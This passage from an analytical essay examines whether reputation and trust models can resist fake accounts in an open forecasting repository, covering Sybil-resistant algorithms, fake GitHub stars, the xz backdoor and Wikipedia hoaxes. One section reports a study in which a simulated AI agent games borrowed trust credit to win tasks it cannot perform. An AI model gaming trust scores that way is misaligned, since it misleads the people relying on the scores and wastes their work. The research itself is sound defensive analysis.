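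The theorem also assumes that the engineer reads the gauge herself. In a shared repository, other people would upload many of the outcomes too. Christiano (2016) notes in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* that learning theory traditionally deals with a single learner who trusts everything she observes, and that nobody had worked out the theory for many users who pool their observations. His dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, adds that traditional algorithms guarantee honest users almost nothing once other users manipulate the data.

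### Letting accounts do only as much harm as they have done good

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that restricts what each account can do before it has proved useful. The algorithm starts with a prediction for one user and lets other people's reports change that prediction one at a time.

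Suppose the forecast of high water is 40 percent and a keeper's report moves it to 60. If high water comes, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and the keeper earns 0.20 in credit. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.36, and she loses 0.20. Before each report, the algorithm shrinks the keeper's influence until the most harm she could do equals her accumulated credit plus a small allowance, $c/n$.

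Here $n$ is the number of fakes the designer wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage she will tolerate. No account can do more than $c/n$ of net harm over its lifetime, so $n$ fakes together can do no more than $c$. The proof holds regardless of how many of the other raters are honest. One fake can push the forecast the wrong way so that another earns credit for correcting it, but this only moves credit between them.

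This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose the designer wants to limit the total damage from a thousand fakes to 1. A new keeper then has an allowance of 0.001 and can move a 50 percent forecast by only a tenth of a percentage point. While her allowance is small, each correct report roughly doubles it, so she needs about eleven correct reports in a row before she can move the forecast as far as she likes. With the same damage limit for a million fakes, she needs about ten more.

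In general, the Influence Limiter discards on the order of $\log(n/c)$ information from each honest rater. Resnick and Sami prove that in the worst case every algorithm with the same robustness must discard about as much. Their proof uses fakes that guess at random. If a thousand fakes each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one will get all ten right, so ten correct answers can't distinguish an informed keeper from a lucky fake. The more fakes there may be, the longer the record an honest keeper needs, so a system that must withstand an unlimited number of fakes has to ignore everyone.

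For a repository where names are free, this rules out the strong form of premise 3. But because the number of correct reports an honest keeper needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of identities, even a weak limit on identities is valuable. At the American price of 26 cents, a million phone-verified accounts would cost the landowner $260,000. An honest keeper needs only ten more correct reports to guard against a million accounts than against a thousand.

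Resnick and Sami expect attackers to lose interest once the possible damage is small. That makes sense for an attacker who profits in proportion to the total error in the forecasts, but the landowner profits from one forecast. The algorithm gives the most influence to those who report honestly, so his accounts can build up influence by reporting the river's daily level honestly, then use it to distort the forecast for a single night. Their net damage would still be close to zero.

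The limit covers only the immediate effect of a report. A false report may do little harm when it arrives but change how the algorithm interprets the reports that follow, and the account loses no reputation for errors that appear later. Traders in a prediction market can attempt something similar. Resnick and Sami consider the threat worse for recommender systems, where an attacker who knows the algorithm can predict its response.

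### Ten billion fake votes

When accounts gain credit for reporting early, fake accounts can vote for a good item just before it attracts many honest votes and take credit for a result that would have happened without them. Yu and colleagues designed DSybil so that such votes earn no credit.

DSybil recommends items to one user, Alice, who finds out whether an item is good by trying it. New accounts start with no trust. If an item's voters have enough total trust, DSybil recommends it; if no item qualifies, it picks one at random. When Alice likes a random pick, DSybil doubles the trust of voters who already had some and divides a fixed amount of starting trust among those who had none. When she dislikes an item, it halves the trust of all that item's voters. When she likes an item whose voters already had enough trust, it changes nothing, because she did not need more help to find it.

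The expected number of bad recommendations is on the order of $D \log M$, where $M$ is the largest number of fakes that vote on any one item and $D$ is the smallest number of honest people with Alice's taste who have together voted for a large share of the good items. If half of all items are good, five people cover 60 percent of the good ones, and ten billion fakes vote on each item, the formula allows at most about 1,200 bad recommendations in total. Yu and colleagues also prove that, with the same $D$ and $M$, an attacker can force any algorithm to make at least about 80 bad recommendations.

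They tested whether $D$ is small in practice on a year of data from Digg, a site where readers voted for news stories. The data contained 44.7 million votes by almost 500,000 users on 36,103 stories. They assumed only one user in a hundred shared Alice's taste. Even so, fewer than five of those users had together voted for 60 percent of the stories, because a few people vote extremely often. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 users.

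In the paper's scenario, Alice reads 20 stories a day from a pool of 100 good and 100 bad ones. Without any attack, 1.3 percent of the stories she reads are bad. With up to ten billion fake votes on every story, against an average of 1,239 honest votes, this rises to about 12 percent. With a thousand fake votes per story, it stays below 6 percent. If she used DSybil for a month before the attack began, ten billion fake votes per story could raise it only to about 4 percent.

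The 12 percent is a worst-case limit that Yu and colleagues calculated from their theorem, and the attacks they simulated did less damage. The result is impressive, but it relies on quick feedback and tolerable errors, which are more typical of Digg than of a levee. A Digg reader knows within minutes whether a story was worth reading and can put up with a few hundred dull ones. A town can't risk eighty wrong verdicts on its levee to learn whom to trust. Models of the river's daily level fit the theorem much better, since their predictions can be checked every day and most errors do little harm.

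### Communities where people rarely meet twice

DSybil requires Alice to encounter the same helpful voters repeatedly, but in a very large repository, two contributors may interact only once. Christiano (2014) studied that case in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*.

In Christiano's model, two of $N$ users meet at random in each round, and each decides whether to deal with the other. If both agree, each gains or loses up to $\rho$. For every pair of users, a central planner keeps a probability that they should deal with each other. All the probabilities start at 1, and a learning algorithm adjusts them as users report their gains and losses. Christiano compares what the honest users earn with what they would have earned if they had known from the start who was honest and dealt only with one another.

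After $T$ rounds, the honest users' combined shortfall is at most on the order of $\rho\,(NT^2)^{1/3}$. He also proves that no protocol can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $\rho\,(NT)^{1/2}$. With $k$ rounds per user, each dishonest user adds up to about $\rho k^{2/3}$ to the shortfall, and the honest users must together lose about $\rho k^{1/2}$ just to find out who is dishonest. If $k$ is 1,000 and the unstated constants are set to one, these losses are about 100 and 32 times the largest gain from a single meeting.

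For a fixed share of honest users, each honest user's loss does not depend on the size of the community. The guarantee holds for every honest group at the same time, so people with incompatible tastes can use the same system. The published version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), emphasises that the system works even when a large majority of users are malicious.

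But the total loss grows in proportion to the number of dishonest users, while the mixture bound and DSybil's bound grow only with the logarithm of that number. Christiano assumes verifiable identities, but digital signatures satisfy that assumption, and they don't stop the landowner from signing under forty names. He acknowledges that his bounds are too loose to discourage an attacker from creating accounts, and suggests that newcomers pay a deposit to cover any damage they might do.

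The protocol also learns slowly. Christiano estimates that in a plausible setting each user might need tens of thousands of interactions, which a better analysis could perhaps reduce to hundreds. A volunteer who files one gauge reading a day would file about 11,000 in thirty years.

### Earning a reputation by agreeing

In each of these schemes, the user or the people she deals with can tell how a decision turned out. For many questions nobody can tell, so designers often reward accounts whose answers match those of other accounts.

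*A Recursive Bayesian Model of Reputation* (2026), a blog post with working code, shows how easily this can go wrong. Its model starts from a few people the user fully trusts and spreads trust outward from them. Each time someone confirms a claim, the weight of the person who made it rises by an amount that depends on the confirmer's weight. An unknown account starts with a weight of 0.5, so its confirmation counts half as much as a trusted person's.

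The update rule is

$$w = \frac{1 + \text{weighted confirmations}}{2 + \text{weighted confirmations} + \text{weighted refutations}}.$$

If forty of the landowner's new accounts confirm one claim by his main account, they add 20 to the confirmations and raise that account's score from 0.5 to $21/22$, or about 0.95, even though no trusted person has checked any of its claims. If a trusted person then refutes the claim, the score falls only to 0.91. The seeded rules in the previous section prevent this because they would give the forty new accounts a score of zero.

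*Truth discovery* algorithms don't need a trusted seed. They start with the answer most sources give, give more weight to the sources that gave it, recount the answers with the new weights, and repeat until nothing changes. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four well-known truth discovery algorithms against fake sources that all give the same false answer. One test used crowdworkers' judgements of whether 1,000 short texts were positive or negative, with about twenty honest judgements per text. The table gives the percentage of texts that each algorithm got right.

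| Fakes per text | CRH | CATD | ACCU | TruthFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 90.5 |
| 3 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 55.7 |
| 10 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.4 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.2 |

With up to five fakes, three of the algorithms beat a simple majority vote by 4 to 26 percentage points, because they rated the fakes as unreliable. Once the fakes carry enough weight, the algorithms rate them as reliable and lower the ratings of the honest workers. With ten fakes, CATD and ACCU did 29 points worse than a majority vote.

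Maguluri and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that an algorithm fails once an item has roughly as many fakes as honest sources giving the same correct answer. On the texts, typically 14 honest sources agreed on the correct answer, so CATD and ACCU failed somewhat earlier than the rule predicts. In a second test, on bookshops' listings of authors, only 4 typically agreed, partly because shops spell the same name differently. Ten fakes per book cut the algorithms' accuracy from 53–58 percent to 1–23 percent. Ten fakes that each gave a different wrong author made no difference, so premise 2 again holds for fakes that don't coordinate.

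Their remedy is a database that ranks sources by evidence from outside the dispute, such as a worker's score on a separate qualification test. One well-qualified worker outranks any number of new accounts, and accuracy on the texts stayed at 92.7 percent however many fakes they added, though CRH was more accurate with up to ten fakes. They concede that an attacker who first passes the qualification test defeats the ranking, because his false answers then count as much as anyone's.

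*Peer prediction* tries to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers, by scoring each rater on how well her report predicts another rater's. If levees are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and keepers judge them correctly 70 percent of the time, a keeper who thinks a levee is safe should expect a colleague to agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The system computes that forecast from her report, and her score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to her colleague's report.

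Two honest keepers average −0.680 each. A lazy keeper who always answers "safe" averages −0.706 when paired with an honest one, so keepers score higher by being honest as long as the others are honest. But two fake accounts that always answer "safe" score −0.545 each when paired with each other. If the system pairs accounts at random, five such fakes among twenty honest keepers already score higher on average than the keepers do. A designer can penalise accounts that never vary their answers, but colluding accounts can agree on any other pattern, such as answering "unsafe" on odd dates.

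*Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a newer proposal for questions where evidence about the truth is weak and late. An account gains influence when the option it supports later gains support, especially if the account chose it early. Support from credible accounts counts for more, and a penalty holds back options that rise quickly without such backing.

He and colleagues tested credibility governance on 100 simulated people, each run by a language model, who had to choose between two scientific theories. Seventy started out supporting the wrong theory. Over thirty rounds, credibility governance moved most of the support to the right theory, while under simple voting and voting by stake, support moved further away from it. Credibility governance also withstood a larger share of attackers than either method. When they rewarded accounts for measured scientific progress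 instead of shifts in support, the results got much worse, which they attributed to noise and delay in the measurements.

The simulated people could all see a noisy signal of each theory's real progress, and most of them tried to follow it, so shifts in support carried information about the truth. He and colleagues say that these shifts fail as a signal when coordination drives them, and that they have not yet tested attackers who imitate credible accounts or bribe others. The landowner could have his accounts switch to "safe" a few at a time, so that each group earns credibility when the next one switches. The penalty might not stop him, because every account in the simulation starts with a credibility of 1, and the published formula gives no penalty to an option whose supporters average 1.

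### Whether more contributors and more errors help

According to Premise 6, both extra contributors and erroneous models add robustness. The claim about errors is partly true. DSybil takes trust away from accounts that back bad items, and ACCU's accuracy rose from 96.4 to 100 percent as the number of fakes increased from one to five. If an account is always wrong on a yes-or-no question, anyone who has identified it can infer the right answer.

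With ten fakes, however, ACCU got every text wrong. Every guarantee in this section also gets worse as the number of possible fakes rises, slowly for the mixture, the Influence Limiter and DSybil, and in direct proportion for Christiano's protocol. The filters learn that an account is bad only after the user has received a bad forecast or recommendation, and when names are free the attacker can then replace that account. What the filters learned about the old account helps only if the new one behaves in the same way.

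Adding honest contributors helps, but how long they stay usually matters more. Yu and colleagues compare two ways of strengthening DSybil. If every honest user had nine exact copies, the loss would fall from the order of $D \log M$ to $D(\log M - \log 10)$, which is a tenth less when there are ten billion fakes. If each honest user instead cast ten times as many votes over a lifetime, $D$ would fall to about a tenth of its value, and so would the loss.

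Extra honest participants help more when the system works by agreement, because they raise the number of fake accounts an attacker needs, though only on the questions they answer. Under the mixture rule, a new honest account improves the guarantee only if it forecasts better than every existing account.

Premise 6 is therefore wrong as a general rule. A repository becomes more robust when honest people keep reporting for years on questions that are eventually resolved, and when several of them cover the same question. Opening it to more accounts doesn't by itself bring about either of these, and it lets an attacker use more identities.

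## How reputation systems fail in use

The guarantees for weighted forecasts depend on outcomes that somebody can check. Many reputation systems instead count other users' ratings, clicks or endorsements, and people who want a better score can try to get those directly.

### Ratings between people who can retaliate

Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay could each give the other a good or bad public rating after a sale. Most ratings were positive and, as Prost notes, largely reciprocal. Traders gave praise early to encourage praise in return, and complained at the last minute or not at all for fear of a bad rating back. *I Scratched Yours* (Jian, Mackie-Mason and Resnick, 2010) studied how many traders rated a partner only after the partner had rated them, a strategy that leaves a sale unrated if both sides use it.

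Fear of retaliation inflates scores. Suppose a seller disappoints one buyer in five, every satisfied buyer leaves praise, and nine in ten disappointed buyers leave no rating. A thousand sales bring 800 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, a score of 97.6 percent. A seller who disappoints one buyer in fifty would score 99.8 percent. The first seller disappoints ten times as many buyers, but the scores differ by about two points. A buyer would learn more from the number of unrated sales, which is 180 for the first seller and 18 for the second.

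Some low-quality sellers went further. They answered a complaint with one of their own, then got both withdrawn.

eBay changed the rules in two steps. In May 2007 it added detailed ratings that only buyers could give. It published them as twelve-month averages, so a seller could not tell who had marked him down. *Engineering Trust* (2012) compares this design with a rival proposal for blind feedback, under which neither trader could base a rating on the other's. In May 2008 eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used the detailed ratings, whose rules stayed the same that year, to measure how sellers' behaviour changed. The low-quality sellers who had relied on retaliation went on to provide significantly better service.

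The eBay evidence gives some support to premise 3, that trust models can tell good contributors from bad, because it shows that ratings can improve behaviour once raters no longer fear retaliation. But eBay had a record of who had bought what from whom, and it could decide which side of a sale was allowed to complain. Two hydrologists who review each other's flood models can retaliate against bad reviews, as eBay's traders could before 2008, and a stranger who rates a model may never have used it.

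### Stars at ten cents each

On GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, any user can give a project a star, and many developers consult star counts when choosing software. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports that merchants sold stars for between $0.10 and $1.62 each, mostly in batches of at least 50 or 100.

StarScout, a detector for fake GitHub stars, searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024, which include 326 million stars, for two patterns. The first is an account that stars a single project and does almost nothing else. The second is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more projects, with at least 25 of them starring each project within 30 days. A merchant selling stars can make accounts look realistic but still has to deliver the stars on time, which produces the second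 pattern.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars as suspected fakes. Some fake accounts also star popular, honest projects, probably as camouflage. To avoid blaming those projects, He and colleagues kept only projects where fake stars suddenly made up most of a month's new stars and were also a substantial share of the total. That left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

Nobody outside GitHub can verify that a given star is fake, but there is good indirect evidence that the detector works. It found 81 percent of the projects and 76 percent of the accounts in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90 percent of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 percent of a random sample.

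Most of the deleted projects were named as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He et al. infer that they were probably disguised malware. One project they could examine had 111 stars, at least 109 of which looked fake, and its code stole the user's cryptocurrency. Fake-star campaigns peaked in July 2024, when one in six projects that gained 50 or more stars had one.

Fake stars seem to be a poor purchase for a project that hopes to last. A 1 percent rise in fake stars was associated with 0.07 percent more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real ones, and the association turned negative after two months. These associations may not be causal, since a careless developer might both buy stars and neglect users. But 84 percent of the flagged projects were active for less than ten days, so a later penalty would hardly have mattered to their owners. The landowner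 could also ignore a later penalty, because he needs a reassuring forecast only until he has sold his plots.

He would also escape StarScout, because both of its patterns require at least 50 suspicious accounts and he has 40. A lower threshold would catch him but also flag more honest users who happen to behave alike.

### Two years of good work

Kaufmann and Leventov cite open-source software as evidence that open contribution works. In 2024 an attacker nearly used the same openness to break into many Linux computers through xz, a small compression library.

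Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent him a first, harmless patch in October 2021, and more useful patches followed. In spring 2022 two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so both identities were probably fake. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. As a co-maintainer, Tan did not need anyone's approval to add code (The Intercept, 2024).

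Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, 28 months after the first patch. On systems that linked the library to their remote-login program, it would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. The malicious code was in binary test files, which reviewers can't read like source code. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public code repository. Messages under more unknown names then urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the new release.

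Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a tool for detecting memory errors was reporting faults (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund, 2024). He traced both problems to xz and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first compromised release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* notes that Freund was not a security analyst and that he acknowledged finding the backdoor by accident.

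The discovery depended on a flaw in the attacker's code and on Freund, who was curious and happened to be running a test version. It also depended on openness, because Freund could trace the fault through other people's software. Debian went back to an older release the day he reported it. This supports the comparison with open source. But the maintainer's approval, which was supposed to keep bad code out, failed because Tan had earned the right to give it. Gaia would replace the maintainer with trust models, which are meant to reward a long record of useful work. A false levee model would also be harder to catch by accident, because it would not slow down anyone's computer.

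### What a good record is worth

A common way to score a record starts from a *uniform Beta prior*, which treats every level of accuracy as equally likely before any reports arrive. After $r$ accurate reports and $s$ inaccurate ones, the probability that the next is accurate is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

An account with 99 accurate reports and no errors scores $100/101$, or about 0.99. If it is equally reliable about safe and unsafe levees, its next report has a likelihood ratio of 100, and the logarithm of that ratio is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. For a report from an ordinary keeper, who is right 70 percent of the time, the logarithm is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. One report from the trusted account therefore counts as much as about five from ordinary keepers.

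If the engineer starts from even odds and five such keepers all report that the levee is unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe rises to 98.6 percent. If the trusted account then reports "safe", that probability falls to 41 percent. Two trusted accounts reporting "safe" would outweigh ten keepers who all report "unsafe".

The formula assumes that the next report comes from the same process as the first 99. That assumption fails when an attacker has built up a good record so that one lie will be believed. The score also barely changes once the engineer learns that the report was false. It drops from 0.99 to 0.98, and the account's next report still has a likelihood ratio of 50.

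### Trust earned on an easier subject

If the repository gives each account one score for everything, the landowner can easily build this record on gauge readings and then use it to vouch for a levee. Separate scores for each subject would prevent this, but most contributors will have reported on any one subject only a few times, so designers are tempted to use evidence from related subjects.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, tested the effects of borrowing among AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. They used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks in simulated apps, such as a phone, a notebook and a payment service. A program had checked every result, so no agent could falsely claim success. Choosing the best agent for each app rather than the best overall raised the average score from 0.743 to 0.784, so separate scores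 for each app had some value.

Xia and Wang then simulated an attacker that was perfect at taking notes and had never tried a phone task. Agents that did well on one also tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86, so borrowing between them looked reasonable. With borrowed evidence at a tenth of full weight, the trust score for phone tasks is

$$\frac{n_p\,a_p + 0.1\,n_t\,a_t}{n_p + 0.1\,n_t},$$

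where $n_p$ and $n_t$ count the agent's phone and note-taking tasks, and $a_p$ and $a_t$ are its average scores on them. The attacker has $n_p = 0$, so the factor $0.1\,n_t$ cancels and leaves $a_t$. A single perfect note-taking task gives it a perfect score for the phone. The system then sent phone tasks to an agent that could not do them. The loss of ability compared with the best available choice rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

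The same cancellation defeats some obvious defences. Limiting how many easy tasks count does not help, because one easy task is enough for the attack to work. Lowering the weight of borrowed evidence helps only if the weight goes to zero. Allowing borrowing only between skills that really are correlated also fails, because these skills were correlated. The loss fell to zero when agents got no borrowed credit for a skill until they had at least one result of their own in it.

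An attacker can get around the rule by attempting a phone task and failing, which makes it eligible to borrow credit. After one failure, the attacker needed 64 perfect note-taking tasks to win phone work again, and after two failures, even 64 were not enough. The rule also denies borrowed credit to honest agents that are new to a skill but would be good at it.

The attack takes so little work partly because Xia and Wang's formula has no prior. With the uniform prior from the levee example, one borrowed success would raise the attacker's score only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the attacker would need 80 to reach 0.90. That is more work, but not much more if software can do the easy tasks. In the river repository, the landowner's accounts could each collect 80 correct gauge readings in under three months.

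### Forgetting, deposits and several signals at once

Letting old evidence fade limits how much trust an account can slowly build up. If evidence keeps only 90 percent of its weight from one week to the next, an account that files one accurate report a week never accumulates more than ten reports' worth. Its score stays below $11/12$, and its next report counts as much as about three from ordinary keepers instead of five. Honest keepers face the same ceiling, however many years they have served. Evidence of lying fades too, and after 22 weeks a false report has less than a tenth of its original weight. For scientific publishing, Prost suggests a slower rate, with evidence keeping 99 percent of its weight each week. This raises the ceiling to about 100 reports, which would hardly have constrained the account with 99.

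In Prost's unbuilt system, a member who judges a paper stakes some of her reputation on the verdict and loses part of that stake if later evidence contradicts her. This deters lying by people who want to keep their reputation, but whoever was behind the name Jia Tan would have lost only the reputation of a pseudonym they no longer needed.

Honest people also risk losing their stake. Prost simulated assessors who see a paper's merit imperfectly and can choose whether to stake anything on it. When tying up the stake cost nothing, risk-neutral assessors judged every paper, and 75 percent of their criticisms were right. When it cost 5 percent of the stake, they judged only 31 percent of papers, but 92 percent of their criticisms were right. Strongly risk-averse assessors judged 11 percent. Prost warns that criticism may become a privilege of established members, who can most easily absorb a loss.

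Prost's main proposal is to compute several signals for each account and rank the account by its lowest one. The signals include how much recognition an author's papers receive, how trusted the people who recognise them are, and how often the author recognises those people in return. An attacker who inflates one signal gains nothing if doing so lowers another. For example, fake accounts can add recognition, but they have little trust, so they lower the typical trust of the author's supporters. The table gives some of his simulated results, in percentage points of rank and before deducting what the attack costs.

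| Attack | Ranked by the lowest signal | Ranked by the average signal |
|---|---|---|
| Established author adds 100 fake endorsements | −58.5 | +5.4 |
| Newcomer adds 100 fake endorsements | −61.8 | +34.3 |
| Newcomer adds 100 endorsements from a mutual-praise ring | −61.7 | −11.8 |
| Newcomer publishes 5 machine-written papers | +3.1 | −10.4 |

Scoring accounts by their lowest signal is clearly better against fake endorsements than averaging their signals, though it lets a small batch of junk papers through. It also ranks honest authors less accurately, with a correlation of 0.51 between rank and true quality, compared with 0.62 for the average. About 5 percent of honest accounts lost at least ten points of rank because one signal looked suspicious. This rose to 9.5 percent among honest people with an unusual habit, such as reading very fast. The geometric mean also penalised every attack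 Prost tried and ranked honest authors better than the lowest signal did, so he does not claim that the lowest-signal rule is best.

The large penalties could also hurt honest authors, because Prost's ranking applies them no matter who arranged the fake endorsements. The landowner could have his accounts endorse the hydrologist to get the hydrologist penalized. In the simulation, an established author lost about 50 points after 20 such endorsements. Fake accounts on GitHub already star honest projects, so StarScout needs an extra step to protect those projects.

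A large group of colluders can also defeat some of these signals. A test that flags the most abnormal 2 percent of accounts cannot catch most of a group that makes up 5 percent of the membership. In a second simulation, colluders in such a group still ranked 34 points above honest authors of the same quality. Adding a fixed limit on returned favours moved the colluders to 27 points below those authors.

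Prost tested floods of papers, fake endorsers and praise rings against the ranking, but not an account that does good work for two years and then betrays its users. The lowest signal may not help against such an account, because Prost aims to make genuine contribution the only activity that raises every signal enough to be worth the effort, and until February 2024 Tan's visible work would have counted as genuine. One signal compares recent behaviour with the longer record, but it can register a betrayal only after someone has noticed it.

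### Criticism without evidence

Someone has to challenge a bad contribution, and the system has to find out whether the challenge was right. Prost simulated this with 1,500 authors who read, recognised and judged one another's papers. After 26 weeks, the system compared each verdict with the recognition the paper had since received from independent readers. If too few had read the paper, the system returned the stake and recorded no result.

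It recorded no result for 98 percent of honest criticisms, compared with 51 percent of honest endorsements. By settlement, criticised papers had an average of 1.4 independent readers, and endorsed papers had 79. Poor papers had few readers to begin with. When Prost removed the effect of criticism on a paper's visibility, to test his initial suspicion that it was driving readers away, 97 percent of criticisms still went unsettled.

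He then made everyone spend 15 percent of their reading on criticised papers. The unsettled share fell to 81 percent, but this left less attention for everything else, and the correlation between honest authors' rank and quality dropped from 0.85 to 0.73.

The trust models in premise 3 would face the same shortage. If a keeper objects to the landowner's levee model and nobody inspects the levee, the trust models have no result from which to learn that she was right. Prost suggests, but has not tested, settling criticism by trying to replicate the work or by convening randomly chosen panels when enough reputation is at stake. Either method would require someone to inspect the levee.

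## Whether bad contributions can be undone: the record of Wikipedia

Suppose somebody inspects the levee and proves the landowner's reports false. By then, those reports have changed the forecasts. Premise 4 is that the repository can repair the forecasts, because nobody can erase earlier entries and Bayesian updates are reversible.

### Dividing a report back out

As mathematics, the premise is right. If the repository logs the likelihood ratio $L_i$ that it gave to each report, the engineer can remove any set $S$ of reports by dividing her odds by their ratios:

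$$\text{corrected odds} = \frac{\text{current odds}}{\prod_{i \in S} L_i}.$$

In the earlier example, ten fake reports of "safe", each with a ratio of 3 to 7, lowered her probability that the levee was unsafe from 0.967 to 0.006. Dividing them out gives

$$\frac{(7/3)^{-6}}{(3/7)^{10}} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{4} \approx 30 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is 0.967 again. The result is exact, however long ago the fakes arrived and whatever came after them, because a product is the same in any order.

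A full log lets an engineer remove a bad report even when she can't divide out its effect. If someone treated a report as conclusive and gave it a likelihood ratio of zero, the odds stay at zero and division can't restore them. But the engineer can return to her prior and multiply the ratios again without that report. The exception that Kaufmann and Leventov admit, for beliefs of exactly zero or one, is therefore slightly narrower than it seems. It still applies to a model that left out the right hypothesis from the start, because the log then contains nothing from which to restore it.

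The engineer also has to know which reports to remove. If she identifies only six of the ten fakes, the other four cancel the honest keepers' margin and leave her at even odds. If she deletes every report of "safe", she also loses three honest ones and ends with a probability of 0.997, which is higher than the evidence supports.

The logged ratios of the honest reports may be wrong too. If the software estimated each account's accuracy from how often it agreed with the others, the fakes could have made the keepers look no better than a coin toss. The software would then have logged a ratio of 1 for each keeper. Dividing out the fakes would leave her probability at 0.5, because the keepers' reports never changed the product. She would have to estimate every keeper's accuracy again without the fakes and redo the calculation.

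The same goes for anything built on the old figure. A planning model might have used 0.006, classed the levee as sound and passed that result to an insurer's model. The ten factors can't be divided out of either output, so the planning model has to run again, followed by the insurer's. The repository can arrange this only if it recorded what each model had used. Somebody who copied the figure into a private spreadsheet will not hear of the correction. If the landowner sold his plots in May and the engineer corrects the record in August, the buyers still own land behind a weak levee.

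### How Wikipedia undoes an edit

Wikipedia is the best available evidence on how well people can undo bad contributions. It has kept a public history of its pages for most of its 25 years, and anyone who notices damage can usually restore an earlier version in a few seconds.

Unlike Gaia, Wikipedia does not weight edits by a computed reputation. On most pages of the English edition, a newcomer's change goes live as quickly as a veteran's. Editors with a good record earn permissions instead. For example, an account that is 30 days old and has made 500 edits can edit some pages that newer accounts cannot, and the community can vote to make an editor an administrator, who can delete pages and block other accounts. Wikipedia's history is therefore evidence about whether people can reverse damage, and only indirectly about trust models.

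ClueBot NG, a program trained on edits that volunteers had labelled as vandalism or honest work, often reverts the crudest vandalism within seconds. Catching subtler changes depends on editors, who keep watchlists of pages they care about and see each change to them. If a page keeps getting bad edits, an administrator can protect it so that only established accounts or administrators can edit it.

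Editors can also ask for a source. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first months, writes that the rules expect a reliable source for nearly every sentence. This lets two strangers settle many disputes without having to trust each other. The rules also forbid *canvassing*, or selectively inviting people who will take one's side in a discussion.

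When several accounts seem to belong to one person, volunteers open a *sockpuppet investigation* (a sockpuppet is a deceptive extra account). They publicly compare the accounts' targets, timing and wording. A few trusted editors, called checkusers, can also look at private data, such as the internet addresses an account has recently used.

An elected committee of arbitrators handles the conduct disputes that are hardest to resolve. Wikipedia's banning policy distinguishes a block, which stops an account from editing in software, from a ban, which forbids a person to edit a page, a topic or the whole site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, can ban a person from all its projects.

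### Minutes for vandalism, years for a plausible hoax

These defences usually deal with obvious damage quickly. *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations* (Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave, 2004) measured how long pages stayed damaged after somebody had deleted most of their text. The median was 2.8 minutes, but the mean was 7.7 days because a few pages went unrepaired for a very long time.

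In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) studied what happened when the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG stopped working for a while. The typical time to revert a bad edit nearly doubled, but people eventually reverted the damage. The bot keeps readers from seeing a lot of vandalism, but people can repair the damage without it.

Hoax articles are harder to catch because they look like ordinary ones. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) measured how long hoaxes lasted after passing a volunteer's first check of new pages. Editors flagged 90 percent within an hour, 92 percent within a day and 99 percent within a year. A hoax that survived the first hour therefore had about a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than a year. The figures include only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, so the real share of long-lasting hoaxes is probably higher.

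Kumar and colleagues also asked people to pick the hoax from a pair of articles, one hoax and one genuine. People were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier got 86 percent, partly by using the creator's editing record and the way other articles mentioned the subject. This is decent evidence for premise 3, that software can learn to tell good contributors from bad, although these hoaxers had no reason to try to evade that classifier.

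One of the best-known hoaxes described the "Bicholim conflict", an invented seventeenth-century war in India. It appeared in 2007 and soon passed a review for "good article" status. It lasted until the end of 2012, when an editor checked its references and found that the main books did not exist.

The Zhemao hoaxes were much larger. A Chinese Wikipedia contributor using that name wrote more than 200 connected articles on medieval Russian history over about ten years. Much of the content was invented, including a silver mine with tens of thousands of workers. She used at least four other accounts to back herself up, and a reader who checked one of her articles against another would have found that they agreed. In 2022 a Chinese novelist, Yifan, read about the mine while looking for material and tried to trace the references. Russian speakers helped him establish that the references did not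 support the story.

Wikipedia's editors could have reverted all of this on the first day, but they had no reason to look up a Russian reference in an article that seemed well sourced and was written by someone other editors respected. Checking sources exposes false claims only if someone does it, and few readers of Chinese Wikipedia could have checked Russian ones.

### One author behind many accounts

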